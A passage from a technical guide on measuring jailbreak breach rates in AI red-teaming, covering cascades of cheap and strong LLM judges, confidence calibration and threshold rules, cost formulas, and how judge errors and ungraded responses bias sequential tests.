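Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the target has answered a forbidden request. The cheap judge reads the request and the response and returns "no breach" with a confidence of 0.97. That confidence is above the threshold, so the verdict is final. For another response, it returns "breach" with a confidence of 0.62. The cascade discards that verdict and sends the response to the strong judge, which labels it without seeing the first verdict.

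```
verdict, confidence = cheap_judge(response)
if confidence >= threshold:
    return verdict
return strong_judge(response)
```

With two possible labels, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1, so the cascade accepts every verdict from the first judge if the threshold is 0.5 and escalates every response if the threshold is above 1.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev takes an instruction, the material to judge and a list of permitted labels. It returns a probability for each label and no written reasoning, which makes it cheap. On a panel of 120 judgments, it cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

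### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. Li and colleagues use the largest of Jev's label probabilities. An ordinary language model also assigns a probability to each label it could write, but the provider may not reveal these probabilities. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* that OpenAI's interface does not return them for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can still ask such a model to state its confidence in words.

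A confidence score is calibrated if verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many judges are poorly calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of human annotators. On average, its label probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with the annotators by 22 percentage points, and its stated confidence was no more accurate. An evaluator who sets a threshold of 0.9 to get 90% accuracy can therefore get much lower accuracy. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold of 0.85 produced 85% agreement in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data.

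Jung and colleagues propose measuring agreement across several simulated annotators instead. They show the judge five examples of one annotator's choices and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new case. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the label probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 0.5. The method reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration gap from 22 points to 9.5 on chatbot answers, and from 20 points to 4 on summaries.

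Simulating five annotators requires five judge calls, which can cancel the saving. On another set of chatbot answers, a three-model cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as judging every item once with GPT-4. With one, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline and reached a verdict on 61% of items, compared with 63% for five.

A useful gate needs a judge whose confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means it separates right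 verdicts from wrong ones perfectly. Jev's AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary preference questions, but 0.73 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers.

Evaluators can correct poor calibration by comparing the judge's confidence with its accuracy on labelled responses. They can also use the labels to choose a threshold directly from the observed errors. Without labels, they have to rely on the confidence score without checking it.

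### Cost and break-even point

Let c be the cheap judge's fee per response, s the strong judge's fee, and e the escalation rate. The evaluator pays c for every response and s for a share e of them, so the cost relative to using the strong judge alone is

(c + e × s) / s = c/s + e

The cascade breaks even when the escalation rate e equals 1 − c/s. Above that rate, it costs more than sending everything to the strong judge. The table applies the formula to fees from Li and colleagues' timing panel, with GPT-6 as the strong judge, so its costs are calculated rather than measured.

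| Cheap judge | c/s | Relative cost at 30% escalation | Relative cost at 60% escalation | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.4% | 30% | 60% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.2% | 33% | 63% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 80% | 110% | 50% |

With a judge as cheap as Jev, the cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate.

These percentages apply only to the cost of judging. In the first section's two pricing examples, a cascade that costs 31% as much as the strong judge would save 14% of the $2,500 total when the target is the main expense, and 58% of the $1,200 total when the judge is.

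### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues' method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human annotators, such as 90%, on the items that the cascade judges. An unlucky sample of labels can still lead to a bad threshold, so the evaluator also sets a limit on the probability of that, such as 10%. The procedure for one judge is as follows:

1. Run the judge on a set of human-labelled items from the same source as the items to be judged.
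2. Start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the verdicts the gate would accept, and how many of those disagree with the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution.
4. If the limit is at most 10%, move to the next lower threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

With both limits at 10%, a threshold passes if the gate accepts at least 22 verdicts with no disagreement, or at least 38 with one. A stricter target needs many more labels. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of accepted verdicts are right, an evaluator needs 299 accepted verdicts with no errors, the same number as for a 1% breach rate.

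The procedure doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, even though it tests many thresholds, because it tests them in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. It can end with a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

In a cascade, the evaluator calibrates each later judge on the labelled items that earlier judges did not settle and divides the permitted error probability among the judges. The last judge also has a threshold, so the cascade leaves some items without a verdict.

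Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, with 500 labels and a 90% agreement target. Over 1,000 random splits, the cascade met the target 90.8% of the time and judged 56% of the items. They compared it with a simpler rule that picks the lowest threshold whose observed agreement meets the target. With GPT-4 as the only judge, this rule judged 58% of the items but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. The rule tends to pick a threshold that barely meets the target in the sample, often by chance.

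The guarantee also held in a test where the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots. That is encouraging for evaluators who want to reuse a threshold on a new version of a target, although a new kind of attack could change the responses more than a new chatbot does.

This guarantee covers only the items that the cascade judges, so a red-team evaluation needs more. The other 44% of the summary pairs would need human labels. If an evaluator dropped the unjudged responses, the breach rate would describe only the clear cases.

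A judge can also have high agreement and still miss breaches. If 5% of responses are breaches, a judge that labels everything "no breach" agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time and meets a 90% target. An evaluator should therefore calibrate the two verdicts separately, with enough labelled breaches to measure how many the cascade misses.

### Setting a threshold relative to the strong judge

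In Li and colleagues' cascade, the strong judge always gives a verdict, so every item gets a label. Their threshold rule limits how much accuracy the cascade may lose compared with the strong judge alone. The evaluator runs both judges on labelled items and simulates the cascade at each threshold on a preset list. An item scores +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score d̄ is the cascade's gain or loss in accuracy.

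With a tolerance of two percentage points, the point rule picks the lowest threshold for which d̄ ≥ −0.02. The lower-bound rule instead requires

d̄ − 1.645 × s_d / √n ≥ −0.02

where s_d is the standard deviation of the item scores and n is the number of labelled items. The left side is an approximate one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. If no threshold qualifies, every item goes to the strong judge.

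Suppose the cascade loses two items out of 100 and gains none. The point rule accepts the threshold because the average loss is exactly two points. The lower bound is −4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule rejects the threshold. With 100 labels, even one loss with no gain fails the lower-bound rule.

Li and colleagues compared the rules in 2,000 random draws from 1,850 preference pairs, with GPT-6 as the strong judge. They chose a threshold on each draw and tested it on the remaining pairs. The point rule's thresholds lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, and more labels did not help. The lower-bound rule reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6% with the same number of labels. A threshold that suits the easier pairs lets too many errors through on the harder ones. An evaluator whose suite mixes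 simple refusals with long agent transcripts should therefore consider a separate threshold for each.

The 5% figure comes from repeated draws on the same benchmarks, so it doesn't cover other kinds of item. The lower-bound rule also shares the weakness of the textbook interval described earlier. If the two judges never differ in correctness on the labelled items, the standard deviation is zero and the rule treats the loss as zero. But after 100 items without a loss, the rule of three still allows a true loss rate of about 3%. This matters most when breaches are rare, because 100 labelled responses with only five breaches give little evidence of how many breaches the cascade will miss.

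### Jev and GPT-6 on preference pairs

In their main test, Li and colleagues asked which answer was better in each of 1,610 pairs. They chose the threshold of 0.9 by applying the point rule to 96 other pairs, and fixed it before the test. Jev judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the gate used the average of the two probabilities. They then simulated the cascade from stored verdicts.

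| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. A cascade can be more accurate than its strong judge if the cheap judge's confident verdicts are right in some cases where the strong judge is wrong. Part of this gain may come from errors in the benchmark's labels. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts checked 29 RewardBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and Jev on 5.

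The cascade cost 41.4% of GPT-6's fee, but the simple formula predicts about 32%, since Jev's two calls add less than one percentage point to the 31.5% escalation rate. Li and colleagues say only that GPT-6's fee varies with the input, but their figures suggest that the cascade cost more than predicted because it escalated the more expensive JudgeBench pairs far more often. JudgeBench supplied 17% of the pairs but, by calculation from the table, accounted for about 37% of GPT-6's total fee, so each of its pairs cost nearly three times as much as a RewardBench pair. Within each benchmark, the simple formula is accurate to within about two percentage points.

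The same could happen in red teaming if long transcripts are harder to judge and more expensive to read. The cost formula then becomes c/s + e × r, where r is the strong judge's average fee on escalated responses divided by its average fee on all responses. In Li and colleagues' test, r was about 1.3.

Switching from GPT-6 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have halved the bill without a cascade, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate on a larger pool of 4,850 judgments. But when Li and colleagues applied the same point rule with GPT-5.6 as the strong judge, the resulting threshold was 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from that benchmark. In a later live test on new data, where Jev alone was much weaker than GPT-6, the lower-bound rule preserved GPT-6's accuracy but saved only about a quarter of its fee.

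Jev's confidence is less reliable when the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. In those cases, 7.9% of its verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A red-team judge could face a similar problem with a long, detailed response that doesn't contain what the attacker wanted.

In another test, three judges tried to detect hallucinations in 200 general responses without a reference text. Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped. The two generative judges did little better. Breach judges often have no reference text either, but they do have a description of the harmful behaviour to look for.

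### When confidence adds nothing

A cascade needs a fair comparison, because sending any responses to a better judge raises accuracy. If the evaluator escalates a random share e, the expected accuracy is

(1 − e) × cheap judge's accuracy + e × strong judge's accuracy

A confidence gate is worth having only if it beats random escalation at the same cost. In an analysis of all 4,850 judgments, Li and colleagues' cascade scored 90.2%, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost.

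*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a much worse result for CLM, an open model that chooses the answer whose numerical representation best matches the question. CLM was a weak judge on all six benchmarks. It chose the better of two answers 48% to 59% of the time, and on a hallucination test it gave every item the same label.

The weaker judge's raw confidence was 24 to 40 points too high. Nandakishore corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This reduced the average calibration gap to at most 6 points. But a well-calibrated confidence score for a judge close to chance is almost always low, so the gate had to escalate 92% to 100% of items to keep 97% of the accuracy of the strong judge, Qwen3-32B. On RewardBench, the cascade scored 85.4% after escalating 93% of items. Escalating the same share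 at random scored 84.8%. On RM-Bench, random escalation did slightly better than the gate.

A cascade can also fail because both judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts. The judges applied written criteria and were scored against human raters' labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' 252 verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% expected if the judges made their errors independently. Most of the 84 errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with each other, so some may be matters of opinion.

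The gate accepts these confident errors, and the strong judge would rarely have corrected them. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades from Jev to the language models on nine sets of judgments. They chose each threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The cascades were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets, and the largest gain was 1.5 points. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data itself, cascades with these language models as the strong judge never gained more than 2.7 points.

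On seven of the nine sets, a cascade still matched the best language model for less than half its cost. The main exception was a set of learners' essays, where Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the cascade cost as much as the language model alone.

These results differ from Li and colleagues' largely because the strong judges differed in which errors they could correct. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, and many of those pairs require solving a problem in mathematics, logic or code. The inexpensive models had little advantage over Jev in applying a rubric. Before building a cascade, an evaluator can count how many of the cheap judge's errors the strong judge corrects on labelled responses.

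### Equal accuracy with more unsafe errors

Do Rosario and Atef, of the software vendor CustomGPT.ai, tested whether judges can tell if a document supports a claim. They used 495 human-labelled claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets, with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the strong one. They chose the thresholds by cross-fitting, so no claim helped set the threshold applied to it.

| | Jev | Cascade | GPT-6 |
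|---|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims approved | 23.2% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $2.92 | $8.93 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. On this measure, the cascade matched GPT-6 at a third of the cost. But it approved about 38 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 approved 28. Approving an unsupported claim is the more dangerous error for a system meant to catch false claims, and it corresponds to missing a breach in red teaming.

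The increase in wrongly approved claims comes from the verdicts that the gate accepted. Jev called 58% of the claims supported, compared with 50% for GPT-6, so it approved more unsupported claims and rejected fewer supported ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The 95% interval for the increase is 1.5 to 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests in the paper, the p-value is 0.057, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

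Escalating the same share of claims at random cost $2.81 and was about as accurate, so the gate again showed no clear benefit. Do Rosario and Atef also found that choosing the threshold on the test data raised the cascade's score from 74.1% to 75.8%, an apparent gain of 1.7 points that would disappear on new claims.

An evaluator worried about missed breaches could use a stricter threshold for "no breach" than for "breach". Data from do Rosario and Atef show how a strict gate could help. Among the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, it approved only 2.1% of the unsupported ones. In red teaming, however, a stricter "no breach" threshold could send many more responses to the next stage of the cascade, since most responses from a robust target are not breaches.

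### Panels that stop adding judges

Some evaluators have several judges label each response and then combine the verdicts. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) gives a rule for choosing the judges before the main run. The rule uses a labelled sample to determine which judges are worth including, whereas a confidence gate is applied to one response at a time.

The procedure starts with an empty panel and splits the labelled sample in two. For each pattern of verdicts, such as "safe, unsafe", it uses one part to estimate how often the correct label is "unsafe". It measures the average squared error of these estimates on the other part. It then tries adding each remaining judge and keeps the one that reduces the error most, after an optional deduction for cost. It stops when no judge reduces the error by more than a preset amount (0.005 in the experiments). It can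 therefore leave out an accurate judge whose verdicts add nothing to those of the judges already chosen.

The procedure then repeats the search within particular groups of responses, and may add a judge for only one group. The evaluator must be able to identify the group without knowing the correct label. Because the search adds one judge at a time, it can miss two judges that are useful only together.

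Zhu and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of task, including responses from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models, with human safety labels. These are the results for a pool of seven judges, averaged over ten random splits:

| Method | Squared error | Judge calls per response |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.118 | 1 |
| Confidence-based cascade | 0.121 | 1.43 |
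| Panel chosen by the stopping rule | 0.109 | 2.29 |
| All seven judges, combined by verdict pattern | 0.129 | 7 |
| All seven judges, combined by a fitted model | 0.107 | 7 |

The chosen panel used a third of the calls and came close to the best result from all seven judges. Its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 83.5% for the best single judge. Combining all seven judges by verdict pattern was worse than using one, probably because seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns and the sample had too few examples of many of them.

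The panel saves money only for an evaluator who would otherwise call many judges, since it makes more than twice as many calls as a single judge. It also used the output of an existing classifier to decide which responses needed extra judges, and the 2.29 calls don't include running that classifier.

Of these experiments, only the one on JailbreakBench uses breach verdicts. In the others, judges decide which answer is better, whether an answer is correct or whether a text meets a criterion. On JailbreakBench, the confidence-based cascade had a slightly larger error than the best single judge and used more calls. This result comes from one benchmark and one version of a cascade, but it is a reason to test a gate on labelled breaches before relying on savings measured with preference pairs. Breach judges also vary widely in accuracy, and their errors affect both the reported breach rate and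 when a sequential test stops.

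## How judge errors change breach rates and stopping decisions

The SPRT calculations so far assumed that every verdict was right. A real judge sometimes misses a breach and sometimes flags a response that isn't one. Its sensitivity is the probability that it returns "breach" when the response is a breach, and its specificity is the probability that it returns "no breach" when the response is not. If an attack's true breach rate is p, the judge will on average report

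observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If a judge has, for example, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true breach rate of 5% appears as 9.25%. Real breaches contribute 4.5 points and false flags 4.75, so more than half of the flagged responses are not breaches. A true rate of 20% appears as 22%, and an attack that never succeeds appears to succeed 5% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is one in three. Most attacks on a robust target succeed far less often than that, so specificity usually matters more than sensitivity.

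Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The formula turns 9.25% back into 5%. It is unreliable for a single attack with few trials, where one flagged response in 50 gives a breach rate of −3.5%. Evaluators should therefore average the observed rates over the suite and then correct the average, because correcting each attack separately and setting negative results to zero would push the average up.

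### The SPRT with wrong verdicts

Suppose an evaluator runs the test for rates of 5% and 20% with this judge and doesn't correct for its errors. An attack with an acceptable rate of 5% produces "breach" verdicts 9.25% of the time, which is close to the 11% at which the score stays level on average. By Wald's approximation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 33%. The exact calculation gives a rise from 3.2% to 29%.

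The evaluator can restore the error limits by testing the observed rates, 9.25% against 22%, instead of the true rates. But the observed rates are harder to tell apart, so the test takes longer. The table uses Wald's approximation throughout.

| | Perfect judge | Judge with errors, original test | Judge with errors, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at a true rate of 5% | 5% | 33% | 5% |
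| Missed breaches at a true rate of 20% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Average trials at a true rate of 5% | 28 | 37 | 46 |
| Average trials at a true rate of 20% | 19 | 16 | 37 |

The original test misses fewer breaches with the imperfect judge, but only because false flags push every attack towards a fail.

The adjusted test works only if the evaluator has accurate error rates for the judge. If the specificity is 93% instead of the assumed 95%, the test's false-alarm rate is about 14%. The test also assumes that false flags are spread evenly over the attacks. If the judge always flags one harmless attack in 20 and never flags the others, its average specificity is still 95%, but the test will record a failure on that one attack after four trials every time.

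Judge errors are a much bigger problem when breaches are rare. With the same judge, true rates of 0.1% and 1% appear as 5.09% and 5.85%. At the acceptable rate, the SPRT would need about 4,800 trials on average to distinguish them, compared with 393 with a perfect judge. A one-percentage-point error in the assumed specificity would also shift the expected observed rates by more than the difference between them.

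### Why more trials don't help

More trials make the observed breach rate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the true rate. After 10,000 independent trials of an attack with a 5% breach rate, the 95% interval would be about 9.25% plus or minus 0.6 points, and it would almost always exclude the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise explain that confidence intervals describe sampling variation but not systematic mismeasurement.

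Stricter error limits can make the SPRT worse when the judge makes errors. If the judge's specificity is 90%, an attack with a true rate of 5% appears to have a rate of 14%, and the score tends to rise toward the boundary for failing the attack. Stricter limits lengthen the test, which gives the score more time to reach that boundary. By Wald's approximation, the unadjusted test fails this acceptable attack 74% of the time with error limits of 5%, and 84% of the time with limits of 1%.

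### How accurate breach judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. One judge was a classifier trained for HarmBench, and the other three were small open language models with a short grading prompt. Gao reports precision (the share of flagged responses that are real breaches) and recall (sensitivity). The specificities and flagged shares below are calculated from those figures and the number of breaches each judge caught.

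| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 3% |

The annotators labeled 45% of the responses as breaches. The same responses would give a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge.

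Errors this large would make the unadjusted SPRT unreliable. With the HarmBench classifier, an attack with a true rate of 5% would appear to breach 20% of the time, so the test would fail it about 95% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, an attack with a true rate of 20% would appear to breach about 4% of the time, and the test would almost always pass it. Real runs may contain more plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so the classifier's specificity could be higher in those runs. Gao also didn't tune the prompts for the language models, which may explain some of the models' low sensitivity, and didn't test larger commercial judges.

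Gao recommends reporting the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision alongside the raw figure. For the classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true rate, because the calculation removes false flags but doesn't add missed breaches, a limitation Gao acknowledges. Precision also changes with the breach rate, so evaluators can't carry it over from one suite to another. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a precision of 82% when the true breach rate is 20%, but only 15% when it is 1%.

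The HarmBench classifier agreed with the annotators on 90% of the responses in Gao's test. It did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which examined how judges cope with unfamiliar attacks and targets. Schwinn and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them on a five-point scale. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, or 22%. (The text prints 78% beside that number, apparently swapping the two shares.)

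Four other judges then classified a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average they did only slightly better than chance. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this. On Llama's responses, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

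These accuracies don't apply to a whole red-team run, because the judges were tested mainly on difficult cases. StrongREJECT had already removed the responses it classified as safe, including most of the plain refusals, so the labels can't be used to estimate how many breaches it missed. They do show that many responses flagged in a red-team run may be harmless, and that a judge's accuracy on its own validation set is a poor guide to its accuracy on new attacks.

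False flags inflate the success rates of some attacks more than others. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and succeeds if the judge flags any one of them. Even if the judge's specificity were 99.99%, an attack that never worked would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 attempts. In one of their comparisons, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest.

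One recommendation is to collect several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real breaches and the errors are independent, it takes 13 flagged responses to have a 95% chance that at least one is real. But precision for a particular attack can differ from the average. If the judge's specificity is 95%, an attack that never succeeds still produces about five positive verdicts per 100 trials, so it will reach any fixed number of them eventually. The evaluator should either compare the number of positive verdicts with the number of trials, as the adjusted SPRT does, or have a person read the flagged responses.

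Another test suggests that cheap judges may need particular care. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested six judges on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Jev, the cheap judge in several of the cascades described earlier, flagged 27% of the harmless requests, while the other five, all language models, flagged 9% to 17%. All six caught between 79% and 89% of the harmful ones. With 100 harmless requests, the 95% interval for Jev's false-flag rate is 19% to 36%, which overlaps the intervals for some of the other judges. The judges also screened requests rather than responses, and requests sent for human review counted as flagged. If Jev had the same false-flag rate on responses, an attack that never succeeded would appear to have a breach rate of 27%, higher than the unacceptable rate in the 5% and 20% example.

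### Judging the same response again

Running the judge several times on the same request reduces only the part of the error that varies from one call to the next. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Jev was the most consistent judge but also had the most false flags. It changed 1.0% of its moderation decisions when it received the same request again, while the language models changed 4.0% to 8.6%.

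Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had a language model grade responses to attacks on models protected by various safeguards. In 6,474 pairs of identical calls, the grader's two breach verdicts differed 4.7% of the time. They therefore graded each response five times and used the majority verdict. One author then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. On the 341 responses where the five verdicts split, this annotator agreed with the majority 56% of the time, no better than chance. In a sample of 80 responses where all five verdicts matched, the annotator disagreed with the unanimous verdict 21% of the time.

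Counting repeated judgments as separate trials would make a sequential test much less reliable. Suppose the judge reads each response five times and always repeats its first verdict, and the evaluator enters all five verdicts into the unadjusted SPRT. The test can then pass an attack after only four responses. With the judge from the first example, an attack that never succeeds fails the test 19% of the time, and an attack with a true success rate of 20% passes it 37% of the time. The evaluator should combine the five verdicts into one and update the score once per response.

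Using different judges helps more, but they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the same correction as for clustered prompts, nine verdicts are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In one comparison of 100 pairs of answers, treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 cut-off for statistical significance. Counting each pair once reduced the z-score to 1.52.

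### When the judge gives no verdict

A language model used as a judge may refuse to grade harmful text. Software that looks for the word "breach" in the judge's answer could then record the refusal as a clean trial. This mistake is serious because the judge is more likely to refuse when the target has produced something harmful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to grade only 3% of responses (240 of 8,003), but 197 of those came from their strongest attack. The ungraded responses were about as long as the graded ones, and none was a refusal by the target. A second grader from another developer graded all 240 and classified 167 as breaches. With its verdicts included, the strongest attack's breach rate against the undefended target was 74%. Without them, the rate would have been 66% if the ungraded responses were counted as non-breaches and 75% if they were counted as breaches. Across the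 affected defences, counting ungraded responses as non-breaches would have understated the breach rate by 7 to 9 points.

The second grader is also imperfect. It agreed with the annotator on 77% of the 197 responses that the annotator checked after the first grader had refused.

Discarding ungraded responses may be almost as bad as counting them as clean. If an attack has a breach rate of 5% and the judge refuses to grade half of the breaches but none of the other responses, discarding the ungraded responses gives a measured rate of 2.6%, and counting them as clean gives 2.5%. Evaluators should send ungraded responses to another judge or a person, and report their number for each attack.

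If no other judge is available, the evaluator can keep two SPRT scores, one that counts each missing verdict as a breach and one that counts it as clean. The attack passes only when the higher score reaches the lower boundary, and fails only when the lower score reaches the upper boundary. Each missing verdict therefore delays a pass as much as a breach would. If the other verdicts are right, Wald's limits of about 5.3% on each error still hold in the 5% and 20% example, whatever the ungraded responses contained.

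### Measuring the judge's errors

To correct a breach rate, the evaluator needs human labels for some of the target's responses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample responses separately from those the judge flagged and those it didn't.
2. Have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, with a rule for settling disagreements.
3. Weight each group back to its size in the run, and calculate the sensitivity and specificity.
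4. Correct the suite's breach rate with the formula above.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with resampled data to obtain an interval.

The weighting in step 3 makes a large difference. Suppose the judge flags 925 of 10,000 responses. The evaluator labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, and finds 97 breaches among the flagged ones and one among the unflagged ones. Without weighting, the estimated sensitivity would be 99% and the specificity 66%. But each unflagged response in the sample represents about 45 in the run, and each flagged one represents fewer than five. With weighting, the evaluator estimates that the run has about 449 flagged breaches and 45 missed ones, so the sensitivity is 91% and the specificity is 95%. The corrected breach rate is 4.9%.

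The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed breach. Finding one breach in 200 unflagged responses is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.8%. At 2.8%, the judge would have missed about 250 breaches, and its sensitivity would be only 64%. Evaluators who care about missed breaches therefore need to label many unflagged responses, even though almost all of them will be clean.

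In a run that stops early, the verdicts partly determine which trials take place. The labelled sample should therefore come from trials that the stopping rule couldn't prevent, such as the first three trials of each attack, which the 5% and 20% test always completes.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the corrected rate's variance that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. Suppose 100 labelled breaches and 100 labelled non-breaches, separate from the main run, show a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If the judge flags 9.25% of 10,000 independent trials, the corrected rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.8 points. Treating the judge's error rates as known would give plus or minus 0.7 points. Almost all of the difference comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so at low breach rates most of the labelled examples should be non-breaches. With 180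 non-breaches and 20 breaches, the margin falls to 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues label a small pilot sample first and use it to choose the split.

For step 5, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a method that also handles clustered data. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured the model's errors on 164 labelled pairs. Each of 10,000 repetitions resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random around the measured values, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A red-team evaluator would resample whole attacks instead of papers. If the judge made no errors on the labelled sample, the method would treat the judge as perfect, so the evaluator should first add one right and one wrong verdict to each group, as Lee and colleagues do in their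 formula.

When the judge is poor, small errors have a large effect on the corrected rate, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number is 0.85 in the example but about 0.05 for Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, where the correction would multiply any error in the observed rate by about 19. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this number before relying on a corrected rate, and measuring it separately for each target. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the number was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the less accurate one appear better, with an interval that excluded the true value. An evaluator who compares two versions of a target should therefore label responses from both.

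A pass-or-fail decision must also allow for uncertainty about the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a test with a fixed number of trials. They convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the observed rate, then lower it to account for the small labelled sample. With a limit of 20%, the 200 labels split evenly and 10,000 verdicts, the converted limit is 22%, and the target passes only if the observed rate is below 18.9%. They also prove that the judge must be accurate enough for this test to be more powerful than one that uses the human labels alone.

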